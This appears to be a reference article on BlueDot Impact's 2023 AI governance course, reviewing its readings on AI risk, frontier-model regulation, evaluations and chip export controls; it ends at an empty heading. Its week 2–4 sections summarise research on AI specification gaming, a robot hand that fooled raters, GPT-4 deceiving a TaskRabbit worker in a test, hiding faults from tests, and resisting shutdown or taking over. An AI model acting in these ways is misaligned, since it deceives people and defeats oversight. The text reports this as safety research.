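# BlueDot Impact's 2023 AI Governance Curriculum

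## Where the 2023 curriculum came from and what it changed

BlueDot Impact's 2023 AI governance curriculum is the reading list for a free 12-week online course about reducing the extreme risks of advanced artificial intelligence through policy. AI governance means the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people develop and use AI. BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that trains people for work on AI safety and biosecurity, rewrote an older list in mid-2023. It first used the new list with a group of participants who met from July to September.

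The readings follow a single argument that BlueDot Impact sets out on the archived course page, *AI Governance (2023)*. Machine learning has advanced fast, and further advances could lead to catastrophe through powerful AI systems in conflict with human interests, AI-assisted bioterrorism, or conflicts that AI makes worse. Standards and regulation for frontier AI, then the most capable general-purpose models, could reduce the danger, but some states may not regulate. A "cautious coalition" of countries that do could try to stay ahead in AI through export controls on hardware, information security and immigration policy, and use its lead to reduce the risks. Or it could bring in more countries through treaties, with compliance checks that protect privacy. BlueDot told participants that there was much uncertainty and debate about all of this.

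### From an optional week to a separate course

The governance course predates BlueDot Impact, which ran it in 2023. It grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its developers intend. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of task.) According to *AI Governance Specialist*, a BlueDot Impact job advertisement from late 2023, governance was at first an optional week of the alignment course, and strong demand led the team to develop a standalone course in 2022.

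A forum post puts the start a little earlier. *AI Governance Course*, which was on the Effective Altruism Forum by the end of November 2021, announced an 11-week virtual programme called AI Governance Fundamentals. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and much early interest in AI safety came from it.) The post said the field lacked an introduction that could serve many people at once and offer breadth, depth and career information. The programme would have eight weeks of readings, discussions and speaker sessions and a four-week final project, taking two to four hours a week. Those parts add up to 12 weeks rather than 11, so either they overlapped or one of the figures is wrong.

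These two dates are consistent if the organisers announced the course in late 2021 and first taught it in 2022. In a later account of its own growth, BlueDot Impact gave a third date, writing that it had expanded from alignment into governance and biosecurity "by late 2024". That can only be a latest possible date for the start of the governance course, since a cohort was already working through the material in July 2023. The accounts written closer to the events deserve more trust.

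BlueDot's founders set it up in Cambridge, England, in August 2022 as an offshoot of a nonprofit that helped students at the university pursue "high-impact" careers. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes on the alignment course, identifies that nonprofit as Effective Altruism Cambridge. The founders had already run rounds of AGI Safety Fundamentals and a similar course on alternative proteins. According to BlueDot's launch announcement, they wanted an organisation that could concentrate on courses alone. By late 2023, BlueDot had moved to London.

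BlueDot inherited the governance course. When it advertised the July 2023 round, BlueDot Impact (2023) described its founders as members of the team behind the course's "previous iteration". Taken literally, that would make July 2023 the first governance round BlueDot ran under its own name, but the phrase is imprecise and nothing else confirms this reading.

The alignment course kept its original governance week after the separate governance course began. In early 2023 governance was still week 7, with about 80 minutes of reading. By then it was the default, and participants who preferred theory could swap it for a week on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. Anyone who wanted more governance reading had to take the separate course, where the reading for July 2023 came to more than eleven and a half hours.

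### The July 2023 round

BlueDot opened applications in June 2023, with a deadline of 25 June. The course cost nothing. It would run for 12 weeks from July to September: eight weeks of reading and small-group discussion by video call, and then four weeks on a project. BlueDot asked for around five hours a week, against the two to four of the 2021 programme. Reading would take one and a half to two hours, discussion about one and a half, and a question session with an expert about one. (That makes four to four and a half; BlueDot did not account for the rest.)

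Organisers would group participants by how much they already knew about policy, and a facilitator familiar with AI governance would lead each group's discussion and suggest further reading. Participants could use the open-ended project to form a view of the field, learn more, or produce a writing sample for job applications.

BlueDot mainly had three kinds of applicants in mind: people with policy experience who wanted to apply it to AI risk, people with technical training who wanted to know how it might be useful in governance work, and students or others early in their careers. It expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these descriptions. It also expected to turn people away, and pointed them to the reading list, which anyone could use without joining the course.

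According to the same announcement, the website had changed its name from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals, and a post within the week would explain why. On 14 June Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder of BlueDot, made a similar promise to a reader who asked about the change in the comments on *Announcement*, a post by peterhartree, Jamie B and colleagues (2023) about audio versions of the readings. Neither post gives a reason for the change. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) still listed both courses as "AGI Safety Fundamentals" on a resource page last updated on 4 October 2023.

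*AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's public page, lists the core readings that BlueDot expected the July cohort to finish before each week's discussion, with estimated reading times. The participant added one paper and labelled it as an addition, so the rest appears to be a faithful copy. BlueDot keeps a later, archived version of the curriculum on its own website. It moved its courses there when it closed the separate AI Safety Fundamentals site, which it said it did to avoid maintaining several platforms. The table compares the July reading times with those in the archived version, which come from the course menu on BlueDot Impact's *Career Advice* exercises page for weeks 1 to 7 and from its *Career Advice* reading page for week 8.

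| Week | Theme | July 2023 (minutes) | Archived list (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to machine learning | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | Potential catastrophic risks from AI | 80 | 76 |
| 3 | Challenges in achieving AI safety | 80 | 76 |
| 4 | AI standards and regulations | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation | 100 | 101 |
| 6 | Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements | 100 | 101 |
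| 7 | Additional proposals | 60 | 58 |
| 8 | Career advice | 75 | 90 |
| | Total | 695 | about 720 |

The July total of 695 minutes works out at 87 minutes a week, just under the low end of the range BlueDot had announced. Weeks 4 to 6, on regulation and the gap that unregulated states leave, take up 300 minutes, and the two weeks on why AI might be dangerous take 160. The course rests on the possibility of catastrophe but covers the evidence for it fairly quickly, and participants spent most of their time on what governments could do.

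### Authors and advisers

The curriculum has no documented lead author. On the course page, BlueDot Impact credited unnamed "subject matter experts" with developing it, and listed Ben Garfinkel, Haydn Belfield and Claire Boine as examples of the leading figures who had given input. This wording presents the three as advisers and implies that there were others. Garfinkel directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford; Belfield worked on AI policy at the University of Cambridge; and Boine is a legal scholar who studies AI. Garfinkel also wrote one of the week 6 readings, on cryptography.

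In a June 2023 post, peterhartree and colleagues credited the alignment curriculum to Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, who created and maintained it. For the governance curriculum, they mentioned only collaboration with "a wide range of stakeholders". That October, the Centre for Effective Altruism also credited Ngo for the alignment course and named nobody for the governance course. On a page advertising the April 2024 round, AI Safety Fundamentals wrote that it had designed the curriculum with experts at the University of Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Belfield and Garfinkel worked at those institutions, but it didn't name the experts, and BlueDot may have been describing a newer curriculum by then.

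The missing names matter more here than in an ordinary anthology because BlueDot wrote a good part of the reading itself. Of the 41 core readings in the July list (counting two short OpenAI documents separately), 11 carry the name of BlueDot Impact or AI Safety Fundamentals. These include the introductions to standards, AI chips and the history of international agreements, which frame much of what the outside authors then discuss. The standards primer, for example, has the AI Safety Fundamentals team (2023) as its only author, so participants could not tell from the credit whose judgement lay behind the framing.

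### What the rewrite kept, dropped and added

Any comparison with the earlier version has to rely on partial records, because BlueDot updated the public list in place shortly before the July course began, and the 2021 announcement's author deleted the original curriculum from the post as largely outdated. The fullest description of the older course is in *What are some helpful AI policy resources?*, an online guide for newcomers. According to the guide, the course covered research up to 2022 on why AI governance might be important to work on now, what large-scale risks AI poses, which actors would steer its development, and which strategic considerations and policy tools might influence them.

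That plan surveys the field and leaves open what anyone ought to do. The July list still begins with risks, but then focuses on one family of policies, namely standards and regulation, and spends two further weeks on the main difficulty, that some countries may not adopt them. Other proposals share a single hour in week 7. The list no longer has a week on the key actors. The closest equivalent is Lizka Vaintrob's overview of AI in various countries, one of five readings in week 5.

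BlueDot's stated purpose shifted in the same direction. In early June 2023, it still offered foundational knowledge for research or policy work on "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. After the rewrite, it promised to teach people about extreme risks and ways to govern them. The older term survives mainly in the archived list's optional readings, such as *Transformative AI Governance: A Literature Review*.

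The July 2023 list moved some readings later in the course. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, a long 2018 report by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, maps the whole field. The earlier course assigned its sections on international security and ideal governance in week 4, and BlueDot Impact's podcast feed has a narration of it dated 27 June 2023, only weeks before the new list came into use. In the July list, the agenda is in week 7, the last of the additional proposals, and standards and regulation take its old place in the middle of the course. Sam Clarke's overview of the "longtermist" part of the field, which is concerned with AI's effects on the very long-term future, moved even later. BlueDot released a narration of it in May 2023, but in the July course it appeared only in the field-building project track, one of four tracks for the final weeks, after the main reading was over.

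BlueDot's own texts are the clearest evidence of what it kept. Six of the 11 in-house readings date from 2022: an essay on avoiding extreme global vulnerability, an overview of basic models of governments and international cooperation, three career guides, and a piece on the technical work that governance needs. The first certainly came from the old AGI Safety Fundamentals site, because TYPE III AUDIO, which narrated the readings, lists that site's governance blog as the essay's original location.

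Another six core readings from 2022 are by outside authors. Their dates show only that they existed before the rewrite, not that the earlier course assigned them. There is good evidence that it assigned Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, since TYPE III AUDIO narrated the piece for the course under its old name. For Holden Karnofsky's two essays from that year, on the difficulty of measuring AI safety and on the problem of deploying AI among rivals, the date is the only evidence.

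One date in the July list is probably misleading. The participant's page gives 2023 for BlueDot's compilation of arguments on why misaligned AI might cause catastrophe, and the text was posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 August that year, according to TYPE III AUDIO (2023). But TYPE III AUDIO also recorded it for "AGI Safety Fundamentals", which suggests that BlueDot carried over an older text. The evidence is not strong, because the narrators were slow to drop that old name and also used it for Dafoe's agenda.

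Nineteen of the 41 core readings date from 2023, and if the earlier course stopped at research from 2022, nearly all nineteen must be new. They are spread unevenly. All four readings in week 4 are from 2023, including *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), which came out in July, the month the course began. Week 5 has three new readings out of five, two of them on AI chips, while the careers week has one out of six. BlueDot put its effort into the policy argument and left the careers advice mostly unchanged.

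### A list that kept changing

The standards primer was already on the curriculum's July list, but its account of Chinese, European and American regulation describes the position "as of August 2023", so BlueDot must have revised it while the course was running. The course started in mid-July, so the groups would have reached the primer's week in early August.

Larger changes came later, almost all of them to the opening week. In July, participants began with Ben Buchanan's essay on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power, two introductions by Ngo, two videos on neural networks by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, and a short video called *How ChatGPT Works Technically*. The archived version of the week, BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, keeps the 3Blue1Brown videos, makes Buchanan's essay and Ngo's introductions optional, and drops the ChatGPT video. The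 new materials explain self-supervised learning (training a model to predict parts of its own data) and large language models, trace the growth of the computing power used in machine learning, and profile the chipmaker Nvidia. The last two prepare participants for weeks 5 and 6, which depend heavily on an understanding of chips and computing power.

The two lists have the same core readings for weeks 2 to 7, which is also good evidence that the participant copied the July list accurately. One reading changes in the careers week, where *Emerging Tech Policy Careers* replaces BlueDot's own guide to careers in US AI policy.

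BlueDot did not date the new first week, but on 30 November 2023 the University of Wisconsin–Madison recommended the alignment and governance courses in *Foundational concepts to understand AI* (2023) and noted that both had *How ChatGPT Works Technically* in their first session. Unless the writer was relying on an older visit to the site, BlueDot replaced the first week after the July cohort had finished, and probably no earlier than December.

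The university's page calls that first session "Introduction to AI and Machine Learning". BlueDot Impact's listing for the self-paced course, on an effective altruism website, uses the same title and seems to preserve the course description from about the same period. Its summary of week 7 refers to "mitigating AGI misuse", while the later archived version has "mitigating misuse of generally capable frontier systems". BlueDot thus removed "AGI" from the course website's name in June 2023 and later from the course description.

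## The case for regulating advanced AI: weeks 1 to 4

The first four weeks of the July 2023 list make the case for regulation. That case depends on three claims: that advanced AI poses dangers, that developers have no reliable way to tell a safe system from one that only looks safe, and that a few careless developers could cause a catastrophe. BlueDot Impact assigned different readings for each claim, and some of the claims have much better support than others.

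### Why computing power matters to governments

Week 1 mostly taught participants how machine learning works, but in July 2023 it opened with a policy essay, Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. Buchanan summarized modern AI in one sentence: machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. Computing power, algorithms and data make up the triad. Buchanan wrote that all three are essential, though their relative importance changes with the technology.

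What a government should do depends partly on which ingredient it thinks matters most. In an example from the essay, given in a participant's notes on the week (*AGI Safety Fundamentals*, 2023), a country short of people who can develop algorithms would turn to visas, retraining and education. A country that thinks computing power matters most would turn to chips. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the essay, said policymakers had largely overlooked that option. They paid much attention to data and algorithms, and China did well in both, but treated computing power as a dull commodity.

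Chips are also easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy easily. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, and the largest models need thousands of them. The participant's notes cite an OpenAI finding that the computing power behind top AI projects had increased 300,000-fold, and CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) put the growth over 13 years at 350 million-fold. A government that can track or restrict large chip purchases therefore has some control over who can build advanced AI. The course left the details of chip controls to week 5.

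That hold does not make anyone's AI safe. Buchanan later worked on AI in the Biden administration, and *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late-2025 ChinaTalk interview, concludes that leading in computing power gave the United States time but did not make it safe.

### How more capable AI could cause harm

For week 2, BlueDot Impact wrote an overview of how AI might worsen existing dangers, including bioterrorism, disinformation, the abuse of concentrated power, and war. Much of it consists of excerpts from other writers. The most concrete section, on bioterrorism, quotes at length from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and note that the price of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months. They expect AI assistants to multiply the number of capable people, and with it the risk, many times over. Jonas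 Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, distinguishes chatbots, which mainly help people who lack expertise, from specialised biological design tools, which could help experts make something worse than any known pathogen.

The assumption that risk rises in proportion to the number of capable people is doubtful, because lack of knowledge is only one obstacle to causing harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a week 4 reading, points out that even well-resourced terrorist groups intent on extreme harm often fail.

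The overview's most vivid example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI system to favour toxic molecules. Within six hours, it had generated computer designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The example fits the course's argument badly because the system was a narrow one. Anderljung and colleagues, whose proposals dominate week 4, exclude such systems from their definition of frontier AI and leave them to more targeted laws. The case for regulating general-purpose models therefore depends on what chatbots can teach a would-be attacker, for which there was less evidence in 2023.

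BlueDot's main concern about war was nuclear deterrence. A state hesitates to strike first if its victim could strike back. If AI helped the attacker find submarines or hit mobile missile launchers, it might hope to destroy those weapons before the victim could use them. BlueDot acknowledged in a footnote that sceptics doubt drones could find submarines reliably, given the vast search areas, weak sensors and short battery lives. Even without such a breakthrough, BlueDot warned, a state that expects AI to make its rival much stronger may prefer to fight early. BlueDot explained how AI could make each danger worse, but not by how much, and gave no probabilities. Safety rules for commercial developers would do little about several of these dangers, because armed forces could build the systems themselves.

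The week's other main danger arises when an AI system pursues the wrong goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down instead, which also raised that face and was easier than stacking.

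The learning algorithm had worked properly, but the researchers had chosen the wrong reward. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases. They expected the problem to get harder as algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm can find loopholes that a weak one misses. Many of their examples come from games and simulators, where mistakes do little harm and bugs are common. But they argue that the real cause is the assumptions designers make without noticing, not the bugs, and that designers would make such assumptions in a real system for managing traffic too. This is good evidence that advanced AI will sometimes do things its makers did not want. Showing that AI would seek power or resist control takes further argument.

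The other core readings in week 2 were Sharon Goldman's article on Auto-GPT and similar AI agents, Daniel Eth's case for technical work on alignment, and Vael Gates's account of what AI researchers thought about AI's future.

### Why good test results might mislead

If developers could reliably test for these failures, they could fix them before release. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes that blog, contrasted AI with cars. Carmakers crash test vehicles, and the results tell them roughly what would happen on the road. Karnofsky gave four reasons why AI might be different:

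- An AI system might hide its bad behaviour. If developers retrain it and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection. Karnofsky compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean while winning seven Tours de France.
- It might behave well only while people are in control, as King Lear's daughters did until he gave them his kingdom. Nobody can safely test what an AI system would do with a real chance to take over.
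- The systems available in 2022 were too limited to show the behaviour that worried him, so studying them was like studying human medicine with lab mice.
- Systems far more capable than people might act in ways that nobody can foresee. He compared preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

There was already some experimental evidence of the first problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human ratings of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The training rewarded anything that looked like success to the rater, which explains the behavior without attributing an intention to the hand.

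Karnofsky expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, and it soon began to ease. Shevlane and colleagues report that ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. But the testers had set up the task, and GPT-4 was deceiving a stranger rather than its own supervisors. The King Lear problem is the hardest to assess, because there was no direct evidence for it and, on Karnofsky's account, there could hardly be any until it was too late. For the same reason, good behaviour in tests cannot refute it.

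Two shorter core readings support Karnofsky's essay. Jacob Steinhardt discusses how deception might emerge in more capable models, and Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that too few people were working seriously on alignment.

Even a deceptive system would cause a catastrophe only if it could overpower people. BlueDot Impact compiled arguments that it could. One, also by Karnofsky, is that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. In another excerpt, Joe Carlsmith discusses the common analogy between humans facing smarter machines and chimpanzees facing humans, which he finds suggestive but "far from airtight". One weakness is that people can shape the AI they build, while chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

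BlueDot meant the compilation to present one side of the case, but it included a short paragraph on sceptics' views. It wrote that most sceptics doubt people would build and deploy power-seeking AI, while some expect strong defences to appear once there are signs of danger. For participants who wanted more, BlueDot listed *What are some arguments for AI safety being less important?* as an optional reading in the archived versions of *Introduction to potential catastrophic risks from AI* and *Challenges in achieving AI safety*.

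Karnofsky's essay partly answers the hope for better defences, because people may not notice the danger signs if AI systems hide them. The sceptics' main doubt is harder to answer, and the course never settled it. To some extent it didn't need to, because people can misuse an AI system that has no harmful goals of its own. Someone who finds takeover implausible could still support safety rules because of bioterrorism or cyberattacks, though probably less strict ones.

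Ben Garfinkel, one of the course's advisers, had shared some of these doubts. In an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he wanted the arguments analysed much more thoroughly before people were urged to leave good work in other fields for AI. He was questioning whether AI should be treated as the most important cause by a wide margin, which regulation does not require. Concern was also fairly common among researchers by 2022. Shevlane and colleagues cite a survey from that year in which 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

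### Ten developers and a 5% risk

BlueDot's essay *Avoiding Extreme Global Vulnerability as a Core AI Governance Problem* argues that catastrophe could happen even if only a few decision-makers choose badly. A single well-meaning organisation might release a highly capable AI system with the wrong goals, or a small share of businesses might release less capable ones. The essay gives two likely causes. Developers could misjudge a system because its effects are hard to assess. Competitors would also have good reason to cut corners if the first to deploy advanced AI stood to win nearly everything, since losing the race would leave them with nothing anyway.

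Small risks add up across developers. As an example (this reference's, not BlueDot's), suppose ten developers act independently and each has a 5% chance of making a harmful release. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one harmful release is about 40%.

Real developers do not act independently, and other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one harmful release |
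|---|---|
| Ten independent developers, 5% each | 40% |
| All ten succeed or fail together, 5% | 5% |
| 10% chance of a flaw in tests they all use, which gives each a 50% risk; otherwise no risk | 10% |
| Independent; nine at 1% and one at 41% | 46% |
| Independent; competition raises each to 10% | 65% |
| Independent; safety rules lower each to 1% | 10% |

Misjudgment probably makes developers fail together, since they use similar methods and tests. This lowers the chance of at least one harmful release, but if the shared tests do fail, about five of the ten developers release harmful systems at once. Competition instead raises the risk that each developer takes.

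The number of actors can also grow. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and users posted it on several websites within about a week. A Stanford team then adapted LLaMA into a chatbot for less than $600. People who copy a model get its flaws too, but each decides separately how to use it.

The 40% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of any real danger. BlueDot's point about a careless minority is stronger. With nine careful developers and one reckless one, removing the reckless one cuts the risk from 46% to under 9%. Rules that only careful developers follow would barely reduce the 46%.

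### Rules for the most expensive models

In BlueDot's week 4 primer, the AI Safety Fundamentals team distinguished standards, which are formal descriptions of best practice and usually voluntary, from regulations, which governments impose. It proposed focusing regulation on "industrial-scale" development, meaning models like GPT-4 that cost more than $100 million. The team argued that these models were likely to carry the most severe risks, and that because few companies could afford them, rules could spare start-ups, most academics and most customers. It also argued that regulators had a better chance of preventing harm before a company trained a model than after other people had copied it.

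The primer considers legal liability as an alternative. A company that had to pay for the damage its AI caused would have a reason to be careful. But it would pay only after the damage was done, and only as much as it could afford, so liability would be little use against a catastrophe.

Anderljung and colleagues work out the regulatory proposal in more detail. They define frontier AI models as highly capable, general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Three features make these models hard to govern. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, when users find new prompting techniques or connect a model to other software. Users can get around a model's safeguards. Models also spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft.

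Anderljung and colleagues propose a system with three parts. First, developers, independent experts, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards and keep revising them. Second, regulators would learn what developers were doing through mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Third, to make companies comply, governments could start with voluntary certification, let a regulator impose fines, or require a licence. A company might need a licence to deploy a model, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. It might perhaps also need one to develop a model, since thieves can steal a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, and thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

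Anderljung and colleagues had more trouble deciding which models to cover. One option was any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer can work out that number in advance, and anyone who can pay for that much computing can also afford to follow the rules. But algorithms keep improving, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and dangerous models could increasingly fall below a fixed threshold. They suggested lowering the threshold over time, and admitted that none of the definitions they considered was fully satisfactory.

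### Using tests to decide on training and release

All of these rules depend on being able to tell which models are dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues ask whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and, separately, whether it is inclined to. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests of dangerous capabilities cover skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, or spreading copies of the model to other computers. Tests of alignment check, for example, whether the model pursues goals of its own or resists being shut down.

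The distinction matters because a malicious user could misuse a capable model even if the model itself behaves well. Shevlane and colleagues would therefore treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Its developer would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment before releasing it.

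The results would guide decisions from the start. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller models and try to predict what the new one could do. If the signs were bad, it could delay the run, change its methods or train a weaker model, and it would test again at intervals during training. Before release, outside researchers and independent auditors would examine the model as well. Anderljung and colleagues suggest how the findings might translate into decisions:

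| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restrictions on release |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Close monitoring, for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | Restricted release, for example with identity checks on users |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot confidently prevent | No release, and possibly deletion |

After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model, and would test any significant update before launching it.

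Some of these tests already existed. ARC Evals had checked whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread copies of themselves. Its head, Beth Barnes, wrote the week's remaining core reading, *Safety Evaluations and Standards for AI*. Alignment was much harder to test, for the reasons Karnofsky had given. Shevlane and colleagues note that a model may say it has no objection to being shut down, but that this doesn't show how it would act if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

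Relying on tests could make matters worse. If developers trained models to pass them, the results would become meaningless. Even if they only discarded the methods that produced failures, over many generations they might still favour methods that produce models good at hiding their faults. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests secret, but they consider evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

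Evaluations have become far more prominent since then, but some of these limits remain. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), tests of dangerous capabilities are now central to the study of catastrophic risk, but the established ones measure isolated abilities in scenarios that researchers designed. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) notes that outcomes also depend on the people and organisations that use a model, which tests of the model alone leave out.

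### The drawbacks of licensing

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead. Anderljung and colleagues concede that it could concentrate power in the firms that hold licences. They suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and action against companies that abuse a dominant position. BlueDot's reassurance that the rules would spare small companies holds for a start-up that builds products on someone else's model, but not for one that wants to train a frontier model and compete with the leaders.

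The leading companies might also shape the rules, because regulators need expertise and much of it is inside the industry they regulate. Anderljung and colleagues recommend consulting widely and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they have overseen. Their own paper illustrates the difficulty, since its 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to the paper, though, being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. Seven of the 24 also worked on the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, so week 4's two main outside readings are less independent of each other than they look. None of the week's four core readings is by a critic of regulation.

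By 2026, governments had adopted some of these ideas. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists requirements in California and the European Union for incident reporting, model evaluation, risk management and whistleblower protection, but no licensing requirement. California's law applies to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had used as an example, and sets stricter requirements for those with high revenue.

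Anderljung and colleagues also feared that companies would move to countries with looser rules. They proposed applying the rules to any model available to people in the regulating country, wherever its developer was based, because companies would not want to lose those customers. This gives a country with a large market some influence over foreign companies that sell there, but none over a government or company that builds a dangerous model for its own use.

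## Countries that do not regulate: weeks 5 to 8

BlueDot Impact called the risk from countries without AI safety rules a regulatory gap, and spent weeks 5 and 6 on ways to close it. If a few careless developers are enough to cause a catastrophe, as week 3 argued, one unregulated country could allow it to happen even if all the others are careful. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that national rules may not protect even the countries that adopt them, because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of an accident or attack can cross borders. States also have a reason not to regulate, since rapid AI progress brings geopolitical advantages.

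The curriculum offers two ways to deal with countries that do not regulate. The first, non-proliferation (week 5), has the cautious coalition use export controls, information security and immigration policy to keep advanced AI from states and groups that would handle it carelessly. The second, international agreement (week 6), brings in other countries through treaties with inspections. The coalition can withhold chips from a country without its consent, but it needs consent to inspect that country's data centres.

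### Controlling AI through chips

Compute governance means using control over AI chips, or knowledge of who has them, as a policy tool. The basic argument for it is that chips are harder to copy than data or algorithms. BlueDot Impact's *Primer on AI Chips* points out that AI chips are also specialised enough that governments could regulate them without regulating most other computer chips. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper whose draft shaped the primer, adds that chips are easy to count.

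A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. In 2023, developers trained all frontier models on chips designed by Nvidia or Google, both American. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only TSMC in Taiwan could reliably manufacture the most advanced chips. Catching up is expensive because a leading factory costs more than $10 billion. TSMC's $34 billion investment in new factories exceeded the $18.8 billion that China's national government had spent on chip subsidies by 2018.

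The United States and its allies had already used this position. In 2020 the Dutch government, reportedly under American pressure, declined to renew ASML's licence to export its best machines to China. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chip technology to China, including exports by some foreign companies that used American software, equipment or staff. Japan and the Netherlands later added their own controls, which mattered because Chinese buyers could otherwise have turned to other suppliers.

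The week's other reading on chips was an introduction by Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Heim set out similar ideas that summer in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for 80,000 Hours. He estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. He wanted a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. When asked whether developers would move abroad to escape American rules, Heim replied that exporters could supply chips only to countries that enforced the rules.

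Heim preferred renting out computing power to selling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a dangerous customer at any time, while an exporter has little control over a chip once it leaves the country. But cloud companies attract customers partly by promising not to look at their work. Netflix rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor, relying on that promise. A cloud company therefore knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not what for. Heim thought even this limited information was a good start.

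All of this gets harder over time because training gets cheaper. BlueDot cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of about 3.3 a year, close to the tenfold fall every two years that Ho and colleagues report. If frontier models followed the same trend, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later and $10,000 after eight. BlueDot notes that there was little public evidence for other fields.

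Rich states can also compensate for worse chips by buying more of them. Chip controls are therefore better at stopping terrorists and small companies than at stopping China, the country they mainly target. BlueDot conceded that excluding rich states might be infeasible. It hoped that delaying them would give developers time to build defences, for example by using a model with advanced hacking skills to find and fix security holes before attackers had a similar model. It didn't know whether the delay would be long enough.

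### Staying ahead without causing the disaster

Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield*, another core reading in week 5, is about how to use a lead if the coalition gets one. Karnofsky imagined companies and governments racing through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger every racer. A cautious developer that hurries may cause the catastrophe itself, but if it stops, it leaves the most powerful systems to people who worry less.

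Karnofsky wanted cautious developers, taken together, always to be strong enough to contain the incautious ones. He wanted them to work on alignment, show others the evidence of danger, and make deals with each other so that they could all slow down. They should publish what makes AI safer but guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights has in effect stolen the model. (Information security belongs in the week because export controls are little use if a rival can steal the finished model.) Once they had a system they could trust, they should deploy it quickly to strengthen defences against everyone else's systems.

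It is hard to know when to trust a system. In principle, a developer should deploy one when the risk of waiting exceeds the risk of going ahead, but Karnofsky warned that developers could easily convince themselves that their own systems were safer than their rivals'. This weakness affects the whole strategy, because an incautious government can also think of itself as the cautious one. Karnofsky found the situation alarming even if safety took only 10% more effort, since so many developers might skip the extra work. He thought governments might have to stop dangerous projects abroad in an emergency, and he mentioned methods ranging from sanctions and cyberwarfare to military attack.

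The week's remaining core readings were Lizka Vaintrob's overview of AI in various countries and Remco Zwetsloot's *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*, which covers the immigration part of the strategy.

### How inspectors could check a training run

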